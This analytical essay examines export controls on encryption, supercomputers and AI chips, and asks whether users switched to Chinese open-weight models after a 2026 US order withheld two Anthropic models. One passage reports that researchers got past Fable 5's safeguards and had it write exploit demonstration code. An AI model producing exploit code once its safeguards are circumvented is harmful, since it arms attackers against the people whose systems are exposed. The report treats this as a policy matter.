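However, software in the public domain remained exempt. Under Wassenaar, this meant software that anyone could pass on without restriction, even if it was copyrighted. A company that sold a strong encryption program might therefore need a licence, while a volunteer in the same country could publish one online for anyone to download. The free program could be a good substitute for the commercial one.

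The United States kept its own, stricter rules. *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* (Hecker, 2000) describes how they affected Americans who wanted to work on open-source encryption or fund it. Such projects could be based abroad. A later survey lists OpenSSL and Bouncy Castle, two free toolkits for adding encryption to other software, under Australia.

The United States announced a much more liberal policy on encryption exports in September 1999 and published the new rules the following January. The government still reviewed products before export and could refuse sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

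### Counting foreign products

In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) looked for encryption hardware and software made outside the United States. They searched the web, trade magazines and buyers' guides, asked for suggestions on mailing lists, and added what they found to a survey that had been running since 1993. In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the search from scratch during a new debate over whether governments should require access to encrypted data.

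| | Dec 1997 | May 1999 | Feb 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products made outside the US | 656 | 805 | 546 |
| Countries outside the US | 29 | 35 | 54 |
| British products | 119 | 139 | 54 |
| German products | 76 | 104 | 112 |
| US products | 963 | not updated | 304 |

At least 167 of the 805 foreign encryption products in 1999 used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard. Any buyer with an internet connection could probably find one of them. This strongly suggests that US rules could not keep good encryption from a determined foreign government or criminal group.

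The surveys are much weaker evidence on whether the rules caused foreign companies to make these products. The internet was growing quickly, and many of the new products protected email and company networks. Some of the increase also came from searching harder or from a single company. Mexico's count rose from one product to six because the researchers found five from one firm, Seguridata Privada. Another reason for caution is that the 1999 survey received money from Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls.

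American products made up 59% of encryption products in the 1997 survey but only 35% in 2016, after the United States had relaxed its rules. The American share might have recovered if export controls had been the main reason for making encryption abroad. But the surveys used different methods, and very few products from 1999 were still listed in 2016. Schneier and colleagues attribute the change to the fast-moving internet rather than to anything about encryption.

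A count of products also doesn't measure their quality or how many people use them. Algeria's only entry in the 2016 survey, a free tool for hobby circuit boards, counts as much as OpenSSL. The 2016 researchers judged quality mainly from marketing material. The 1999 researchers obtained a number of foreign products and found them comparable to American ones on average, though quality varied widely in both groups.

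Individual companies give better evidence of displacement. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in the export versions of American web browsers. Within about four years it had half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a US government advisory committee quoted by Hoffman and colleagues. Encryption brought in 10% or less of Brokat's revenue, but the company had used the limits on what American companies could sell to win a much larger business.

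Another company, Baltimore Technologies, sold a program that worked with American browsers. When a browser was limited to 40-bit encryption, the program sent its web traffic through separate software with 128-bit encryption. Customers kept the American browser and bought the stronger encryption elsewhere, so sales figures might show an extra foreign product without any loss of American browser sales.

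### What the controls did delay

Defenders of the encryption rules could argue that most people didn't use the strong products that existed abroad. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that American software still dominated world markets. It also found that export controls may have discouraged American companies from adding stronger security to their general-purpose software.

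Few people go looking for encryption; most use whatever comes with their browser or email program. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign, a critic of the rules, called export controls the most powerful obstacle to encryption's development and free flow. If it was right, the rules delayed protection for ordinary users much more than for people with a particular reason to hide something. Whether that counts as success depends on whose messages a government wanted to read. The delay also left ordinary users more exposed to criminals and other governments.

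Defenders of the controls have a simpler case for computers. Goodman and colleagues report that China could neither import the advanced machines it wanted nor develop internationally competitive ones. The House Select Committee that reported the clustering also says, in *High Performance Computers*, that American workstations gave China a major increase in computing power when the United States relaxed its rules. The committee judged that China was using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work. If so, the earlier scarcity had probably made some of that work slower or more expensive, although China had built nuclear weapons long before it had such machines.

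The controls may not have cost American companies as much as they claimed, either. China bought $780 million of American computers and components in 2004, only about 3% of US exports of those goods, though this figure doesn't measure how much more China would have bought without the controls.

### What made control last

Supercomputer controls lasted as long as they did partly because few companies made the machines. In 1984 the United States and Japan could cover nearly the whole market with an agreed list of about ten models. No such list was possible for encryption by 1999, when Hoffman and colleagues found 512 foreign companies making or distributing it in at least 67 countries.

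Traditional supercomputers were also hard to move unnoticed, because one might need liquid cooling, a special power supply and its own room. Governments could also get some diverted machines returned or moved. The Changsha computer returned to the United States within months, and after two years of negotiations Russia moved the IBM machines out of its nuclear laboratory. Illegal copies of software are harder to deal with, because a government that deletes one may not know how many others exist.

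The largest machines also needed regular servicing, and manufacturers relied on their engineers to notice misuse by customers. Small workstations could run for years with little help, and companies often sold them through dealers and lost track of them. Manufacturers told the Stanford researchers that tracking became difficult at between about 200 and several thousand machines, far fewer than the number of AI chips in use today.

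None of this would have preserved the thresholds for long once ordinary computers could do the same work. In the mid-1990s, makers replaced their more powerful workstations every 18 months to two years. Goodman and colleagues estimated that such a machine became uncontrollable about two years after it first went on sale, when many were in use and a second-hand market had developed. A control on a given level of computing power could therefore delay its spread, but officials needed to raise the threshold again within a few years.

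## Where has AI development moved under limits on chips?

In the 1990s, US officials kept raising the export threshold for computers as ordinary machines caught up with it. Between 2022 and 2025, they mostly tightened the limits on AI chips for China, even as the chips kept improving. A Chinese developer that cannot buy the best Nvidia chips can use them in a third country, which moves AI computing there. It can also keep its computing in China by paying smugglers to bring the chips in, or by managing with Chinese chips and cheaper training methods.

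### The rules since 2022

The United States imposed the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), they covered advanced AI chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment. The United States tightened the limits on both chips and equipment a year later.

American companies do not make every machine a chip factory needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government had kept those from China since before 2022. In 2023 the Netherlands also began requiring licences for some of ASML's less advanced machines, and Japan did the same for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The equipment controls therefore came to resemble a supplier agreement, although each government still runs its own licensing. Chinese factories could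 still buy a lot of equipment, judging by the rise in European and Japanese machine exports that Bonnet and colleagues found.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security changed the rules for chips and equipment again with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The United States also put controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says in its summary, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, that the aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry.

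The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with some exceptions, and put the weights of certain AI models under export control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, which had never been enforced, but did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

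The United States has also loosened some of its limits. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, which The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) describes as a reversal of years of policy. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would consider applications for the H200 and a comparable AMD chip case by case. Conditions include independent checks and protecting supply for American customers, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. The US government takes 25% of the sales. Nvidia still cannot sell its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

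### Chips made for the Chinese market

The October 2022 rule restricted chips based on their calculating speed and how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia kept the calculating speed but reduced the data exchange speed to make the A800 and H800 for China. When the United States restricted those chips too in October 2023, Nvidia designed the much slower H20.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many of each chip Chinese customers legally bought and converts those counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of calculations per second.

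| Nvidia chip | Sold to China | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020–2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | 2022–2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 2022–2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2023–April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The first threshold achieved little, since an H800 could calculate as fast as an H100. The second achieved more, since Chinese customers bought almost 13 times as many H20s as H800s but got less than twice the total calculating speed.

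That comparison is more relevant to training models than to running them. Running a finished model requires fetching data from memory quickly, and Nvidia gave the H20 unusually fast memory. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than an H100 for this work. The 2023 rule may therefore have held back the training of Chinese models much more than their use.

### Renting chips in third countries

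Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent many of the chips it could not import. An investor told AFP that a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor, for example, could hold Nvidia chips in full compliance with US rules while a customer in Shenzhen used them remotely (The Korea Times, *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*, 2026). White House adviser Michael Kratsios said the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

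Nobody outside the companies seems to know how much computing power China rents this way. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 1.8 million and 4.8 million. Legal imports account for about 460,000 and smuggled chips for roughly 450,000, which leaves about 1.9 million for Chinese-made chips and foreign rental together. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing Chinese AI models need, also came to about 2.8 million. Both estimates involve a lot of guesswork, so their agreement may be partly luck.

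Renting computing power abroad is a clear way for AI development to move, but US chip controls do not explain all of Johor's data centres. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to early 2022 because of the power and land they use, and some developers went across the border to Johor instead. Western cloud companies also built there for their own customers. The controls gave Chinese companies another reason to rent in Johor, where the industry was already growing.

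In November 2025 the US government approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both countries' governments want large AI industries and have the money and energy to build them. Because the United States permitted these sales, they are weak evidence that denying chips to China moved AI development to the Gulf. Chinese companies could still move some of their development there by renting the chips, which is one reason the United States attached security conditions to the sales.

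The US government moved to restrict chip rental in mid-November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company whose headquarters or parent is in China or certain other countries. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips to recommend products or posts.

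National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of "total processing performance". Like the 1991 score for supercomputers, this measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000:

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports the same figure. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share computing work. A Chinese company could apparently stay below it by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Like the workstation clusters of the 1990s, chips split up this way would suit some work much better than other work. They would be better for running models or small experiments, for example, than for one large training run.

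The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Separately, exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company and meets reporting requirements. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved companies. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

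It is too early to tell where the displaced customers will go, and the rule may face a legal challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that its regulations did not cover computing services because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had also backed a bill to give it power over these services, which suggests that it doubted existing law was enough.

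### Smuggled servers

The best evidence of smuggling comes from criminal cases, though these cover only the schemes that investigators found. In Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling. He and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors say that workers in US warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels with labels from an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and that the paperwork described the chips as generic computer parts.

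A larger alleged scheme used a company in Southeast Asia as the supposed customer. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* says the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. The conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to fool inspectors, and used a hair dryer to move the serial-number stickers. One of the three defendants has since pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

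In October 2026 US authorities arrested a California company owner whom prosecutors accuse of smuggling more than $300 million of hardware to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a $7.6 million order for 27 H100 servers. If each server held eight chips, as is usual, the order cost about $35,000 per chip. At that price the $160 million in the Gatekeeper case would buy only about 4,500 chips.

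Estimates of all smuggling are far higher.

CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases and warns that its figure describes a range of possibilities, not a count of confirmed shipments. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, then allowed for undetected smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports the highest estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which has not published a breakdown.

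| Estimate | Period | Smuggled to China |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | About 312,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| SemiAnalysis | Recent years | Hardware using over 1.5 gigawatts, perhaps 1.5 million chips |

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although two countries' customs figures often disagree for other reasons.

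Smuggled chips still come from Nvidia, and the computing still happens in China, so smuggling does not displace supply as Turkish drones may have displaced American ones. Intermediaries in Malaysia or Singapore earn a profit, but their countries gain no AI industry from servers that only pass through. The controls do raise the price. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that black-market prices had doubled within a few months.

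### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, is the main domestic alternative to Nvidia. It reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally that year, according to Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*. Chinese buyers evidently still preferred Nvidia, even though most of the Nvidia chips they could buy were less powerful than those sold elsewhere.

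Huawei's chips remain far weaker than Nvidia's. According to Feith's *AI American Dream*, published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's 950PR, new in 2026, still lags Nvidia's H100 from 2022. A developer can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but this takes more electricity and engineering.

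Huawei cannot make enough chips for that either. Feith cites estimates of 2026 output from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's B300 chip. The United States would produce about 6.89 million and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000, or roughly 1% to 2% as much. These figures adjust for chip quality, like the "units' worth of capability" in the earlier displacement example. Huawei's sales may replace many Nvidia chips one for one but much less of their computing power.

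Most Chinese developers have continued to train on American hardware. Expansión reports that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. There have since been signs of change. *The Dark Pool*, a China AI Dispatch newsletter, reports that DeepSeek's V4 model could run on Huawei chips from its first day in April 2026. It also says the developer Zhipu trained its GLM-5.1 on 100,000 of Huawei's 910Bs, which would be a major step if independently confirmed. But an analyst at the research firm Omdia told AFP in late 2026 that Chinese companies were still training their models on cutting-edge Nvidia chips.

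### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million model

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its V3 model in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason through a problem before answering. Gomes (2026) sees R1 as evidence that export controls alone cannot prevent the development of highly capable models, because a company under severe hardware restrictions claimed that its model rivaled leading systems at a fraction of the cost (*The Open-Weight Paradox*).

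DeepSeek developed V3 under looser restrictions than this suggests. The company says in its technical report that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s, which matched the H100 in calculating speed and which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek has also acknowledged using older A100s in early experiments for R1. If so, its success owed a good deal to the loose first version of the controls, and it doesn't show what a developer could do with Chinese chips alone. Outside analysts have suspected that the company had many more Nvidia chips than it used for V3. In December 2025, the news site The Information linked a newer DeepSeek model to smuggled chips, according to the Korea Times.

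The famous training cost is a simple multiplication in the same technical report:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour = $5.576 million

The $2 is an assumed rental price. The total covers V3's official training run and, as DeepSeek wrote, leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Buying 2,048 chips at the $35,000 price in the California purchase order would cost about $72 million. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, which excludes the cost of V3. Comparing either figure with an American company's whole research budget exaggerates DeepSeek's efficiency.

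Even so, V3 was cheap to train for a model of its quality. One reason was its mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters to process any one piece of text. American researchers had published the idea years before the chip controls, and DeepSeek would have had good commercial reasons to use it however many chips it had.

Scarcity better explains how DeepSeek handled traffic between chips. The H800's main weakness was its slower connections. DeepSeek's engineers set aside part of each chip to manage communication and arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them. A developer with unrestricted H100s would have had less need for this. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money.

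Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly in line with the general fall in costs. In his view, it came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a cost that was lower but not surprisingly so. Amodei runs a competitor and supports chip controls, so he had an interest in this conclusion. But costs were falling quickly elsewhere too. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. That figure is for running models, so it supports the general trend but does not show how much cheaper V3 should have been to train.

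We can't observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips. Scarcity probably influenced which efficiencies the company worked on, especially in communication between chips, but much of the total saving would probably have come anyway. The US government has accused Chinese developers of training their models to imitate American ones, so some of the saving may also have come from other companies' work.

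Efficient training makes a fixed threshold weaker. Under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company can still rent 750 H100s from a foreign data centre that does not need a licence to supply them. Those chips could complete the 2.788 million chip-hours of V3's training in about 155 days. A developer could therefore in principle repeat the training run that alarmed Washington in 2025, although the strongest models of 2026 required far more computing power. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies with many more chips could use them too.

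### A growing industry and a shortage

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned in November 2026, long warned that the restrictions were fuelling competitive Chinese alternatives. Nvidia stood to gain from looser rules, but developments in China give his warning some support. To help its own industry, the Chinese government discourages companies from buying American AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than planned.

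China wanted to be self-sufficient in chips before the controls began. The controls probably did more to change the choices of Chinese customers, who had been happy to buy from Nvidia. Huawei has announced a date, but that is still a long way from mass production.

The evidence for a shortage is currently stronger. China's share of the world's AI computing power is small on every measure, though the measures differ in what they include.

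| Source | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading AI chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% |
| ChinaTalk | Chips in China, including smuggled ones, plus computing power used abroad | About an eighth |
| Gomes | Performance of large groups of AI chips, 2025 data | About 15% |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that the first share has fallen over time. The United States has about three-quarters of the total on the measure Gomes uses. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months worldwide, so Huawei's share can fall even if it increases production quickly.

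Without the controls, Chinese companies would almost certainly have bought many more of Nvidia's best chips, as their smuggling and rental suggest. The controls therefore probably caused much of the shortage, though Beijing now causes some of it by limiting purchases that Washington would allow. The shortage is only a means to an end, and it does not measure how far Chinese models lag behind the American frontier. Chinese developers have continued to release strong models that many people use.

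On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there was a "paucity of orders" for the H200 from China as it tries to build its own chips, and that China was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is one side's account, and Bessent's department had directed the new rental rule a few days earlier. The Korea Times reports that American conditions have also made H200 shipments hard to approve. Few orders could therefore mean that Chinese companies do not want the chip, that their government will not let them buy it, or that they expect the sale to fall through. The first explanation is the least convincing, given the size of the black market.

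American export limits also work against each other to some extent. Limits on chip sales give Huawei customers who might otherwise buy from Nvidia, while limits on equipment and memory make it harder for Huawei to supply them. If the limits on equipment and memory hold, which depends partly on the Netherlands and Japan, China could have both a protected chip industry and a chip shortage for years. Huawei would then have few chips to export, so a third country that wanted to build large AI data centres would still have to buy mainly American chips. Turkey's drone makers, by contrast, could supply dozens of countries within a few years.

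## Do users switch to open-weight models when the strongest models are withheld?

Huawei may have few chips to export for years, but Chinese developers already export open-weight models as free downloads. In June 2026 the US government withheld two of the strongest American models for less than three weeks. By July, Chinese models had record shares of the traffic on a service that many programmers use to choose between models. Most of the rise came before the government's order, and companies that explained their switch usually cited price, although some commentators linked the rise to the order.

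### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and was released for general use. Mythos has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive required the company to cut off access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

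The directive did not bar Americans, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. In a guide for clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig says that AI companies should now consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. If a developer could do that, a similar order would cut off only foreign users, who would then have more reason than Americans to look for another supplier.

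The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration.

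Anthropic wanted the order lifted, so it had an interest in playing down the finding. Still, if its tests were right, a foreigner barred from using Fable could have done that task with a Chinese model. But Anthropic describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, so the cybersecurity partners who lost it had no equal substitute.

They were also the first to get access back. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that there were about 100 of them. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security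 commitments. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

The version that came back was slightly more restrictive. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When it does, the older Opus 4.8 answers Fable's users instead.

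OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, was also scarce at the time. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was asked to limit it to vetted partners. The Anthropic order was therefore not the only restriction facing someone who wanted the best American model in late June. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were both available, and for most work either was a closer replacement for Fable than a Chinese model.

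### Usage before, during and after

Most of the evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models from different companies. It measures usage in tokens, the short pieces of text (often parts of words) that models read and write and developers pay for.

Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) analyses the platform's weekly figures for the year to 14 April 2026, covering the nine largest developers each week. CNBC reported separate figures for US companies on the platform. Human Progress quotes these, and Quartz (2026) adds earlier averages. Fortune (2026) and eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) give figures for July, after Fable's return.

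Chinese models' share of tokens on OpenRouter:

| | 2025 | Spring 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 15% (April) | 52% (April) | Over 60% |
| US companies | 4.5% (January to June) | Over 30% every week from 8 February, with a peak of 46% | 58% to 63% |

The June order can't explain the platform-wide rise from 15% to 52%, because that was complete two months earlier. It isn't needed to explain the July figure either. The Chinese share had been growing by 37 percentage points a year, or about 3.1 a month. Three more months at that pace would have produced almost the same result with no order at all:

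52 + (3 × 3.1) = about 61%

This projection is rough because the April and July figures may not count exactly the same traffic, and no share can rise at a constant rate indefinitely. But it does mean that the platform-wide figures show no obvious jump that needs a special explanation.

Chinese models also gained most of that share without taking work away from American ones. Total tokens on the platform increased 11-fold over the year Codesota covers. Anthropic's rose 5.5-fold and Google's fourfold, so both companies handled far more work even as their shares fell by half or more.

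Some reports make the change look even larger. SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from a Shanghai university, gives 12.96 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 3.03 trillion for American ones in the week of 30 March, but the American figure probably covers only the most popular models. The platform's total that week was 27 trillion, which leaves 11 trillion assigned to neither country. Codesota's figures imply that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI alone handled nearly 7 trillion a week at about that time.

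Figures from the first days of the suspension show little disruption. In the week ending 15 June, OpenRouter's traffic grew from 44.6 trillion to 47.1 trillion tokens, according to Digital Today, a Korean news site. Four of the five most-used models were Chinese, with DeepSeek V4 Flash first. The other was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the order did not affect. But only about three days of that week came after the order, so these figures are weak evidence about companies that needed longer to switch.

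The figures for US companies support the claim best. Their use of Chinese models was at most 46% in the period CNBC covered, but around 60% in July. This large, rapid rise came within weeks of the order. A company that lost Fable overnight might well have spent June testing alternatives and moved its work in July.

The size of the jump is uncertain, though. eWeek cites Bloomberg for the 60% figure and the investment site GuruFocus for 63% in the first week of July. Fortune calls 58% in mid-July a record, which can't be right if it was measured the same way as GuruFocus's earlier 63%. CNBC gives a peak of 46%. Its article was published on 7 July, so its data should cover most or all of the suspension. If its figures are comparable with the others, the sharpest rise came after American companies could use Fable again.

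The order also could have displaced only a limited amount of traffic directly. Anthropic's models together accounted for about 12% of tokens in the spring, and the order removed two of them. One had never been on general release, and customers had been using the other for only three days.

### What router figures leave out

OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* covers only people who reach models through OpenRouter, so it leaves out banks that buy directly from Anthropic and office workers with ChatGPT subscriptions. OpenRouter's users are disproportionately independent developers, according to *China's cheap AI flood* by Sinolytics, a consultancy that specialises in China. Many developers presumably choose a router because it makes switching easy, so they are more likely than most customers to switch to a cheaper model.

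Counting tokens instead of money also favours cheap models. By Codesota's averages, a million tokens cost $7.95 from Anthropic and $0.30 from DeepSeek. Suppose a company spends $1,000 a month with Anthropic, then moves $100 of that to DeepSeek and uses everything it pays for:

$900 / $7.95 = 113 million Anthropic tokens

$100 / $0.30 = 333 million DeepSeek tokens

DeepSeek now has about 75% of the company's tokens and 10% of its spending. The company would appear to have mostly abandoned Anthropic if usage were measured in tokens, but Anthropic's revenue from the company would fall by only 10%.

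The same pattern holds across the whole platform. Codesota estimated each developer's revenue by multiplying its tokens by its average price. In spring 2026, Chinese developers had 52% of the tokens but only about 22% of the estimated revenue, while Anthropic had 12% of the tokens and 46% of the revenue. The estimates rely on listed prices and typical usage, so they may differ from what customers paid.

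Spending data from outside OpenRouter show a much smaller change. Ramp tracks its business customers' spending. Among those paying for AI, the share using model-serving platforms, which offer open-source and Chinese models, rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, according to Fortune (2026). This share doesn't show how much businesses spend on the platforms, and some may use them only for American models. Even so, it suggests that about 94% of Ramp's AI-buying customers were not paying for such a platform a month after the suspension began.

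Router data can also miss use of Chinese models. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers sends no tokens through OpenRouter and may not appear in Ramp's figures. Nobody knows how much use is missed this way, but the companies with the engineers to run their own models are often large, so a few could account for a lot of it.

### Cheaper models and newer ones

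The price gap was wide enough to attract customers without any government action. Justin Summerville, an analyst at OpenRouter, told CNBC that Chinese open-source models were 60% to 90% cheaper than the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Sinolytics compares DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.8, at $25, or about 89 times as much. These two models are near opposite ends of the market, so few customers would have been choosing between them for the same task.

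Lindy, a San Francisco startup that makes AI assistants for email and calendars, moved all its work from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's in June, the month of the order. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, told NPR that Anthropic had been the company's largest expense, costing more than its payroll (*American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, 2026). DeepSeek was ten times cheaper, and he called switching "a very, very simple business decision". A chart of model use could easily make such a switch look like a response to the order.

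Larger companies had similar concerns. Uber's chief executive said in June that the company had used up its annual AI budget in one quarter. Digital Today notes that several US AI companies were also moving away from flat-rate subscriptions, which made heavy use more expensive. On 19 June, a week into the suspension, PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) attributed the switch to Chinese models to rising fees. Sataua's *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (2026) gave the same explanation in July.

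Companies don't always give reporters their full reasons for choosing a supplier. A business might prefer to say that it is saving money than that it no longer trusts its government to leave its software alone. But the price differences are real, and they existed throughout the months when the Chinese share was rising and there was no order to explain it.

Many users were also satisfied with slightly worse models. Eugene Cheah, who runs the model-hosting company Featherless, compared the choice to one between a Ferrari and a Honda. Another user, Meinhold, told Fortune (2026) that Chinese models were "pretty close on code and research" and good enough at a few cents per million tokens. Experts quoted by NPR put them six to twelve months behind the best American models. People content with that gap had little need for Fable, so withholding it would not have changed their choice.

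New Chinese models are another explanation for the rise during the summer. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June. On Vercel, a platform for building websites and AI applications, the model's daily token use grew about 27-fold in the first full week and its customers about 80-fold. Such multiples are easy to reach because a new model starts with almost no users, but Vercel said no other model released in 2026 had been adopted as quickly. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said GLM-5.2 reportedly came within 1% of Opus 4.8 on a major test of AI agents, at a fifth of the cost.

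Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July, when American customers had Fable back. People downloaded the Kimi app more than 930,000 times in the week after K3's release, three times as many as the week before. US downloads rose nearly fivefold, to about 86,000. Nobody was withholding Fable at the time, so a popular release was evidently enough to attract these users.

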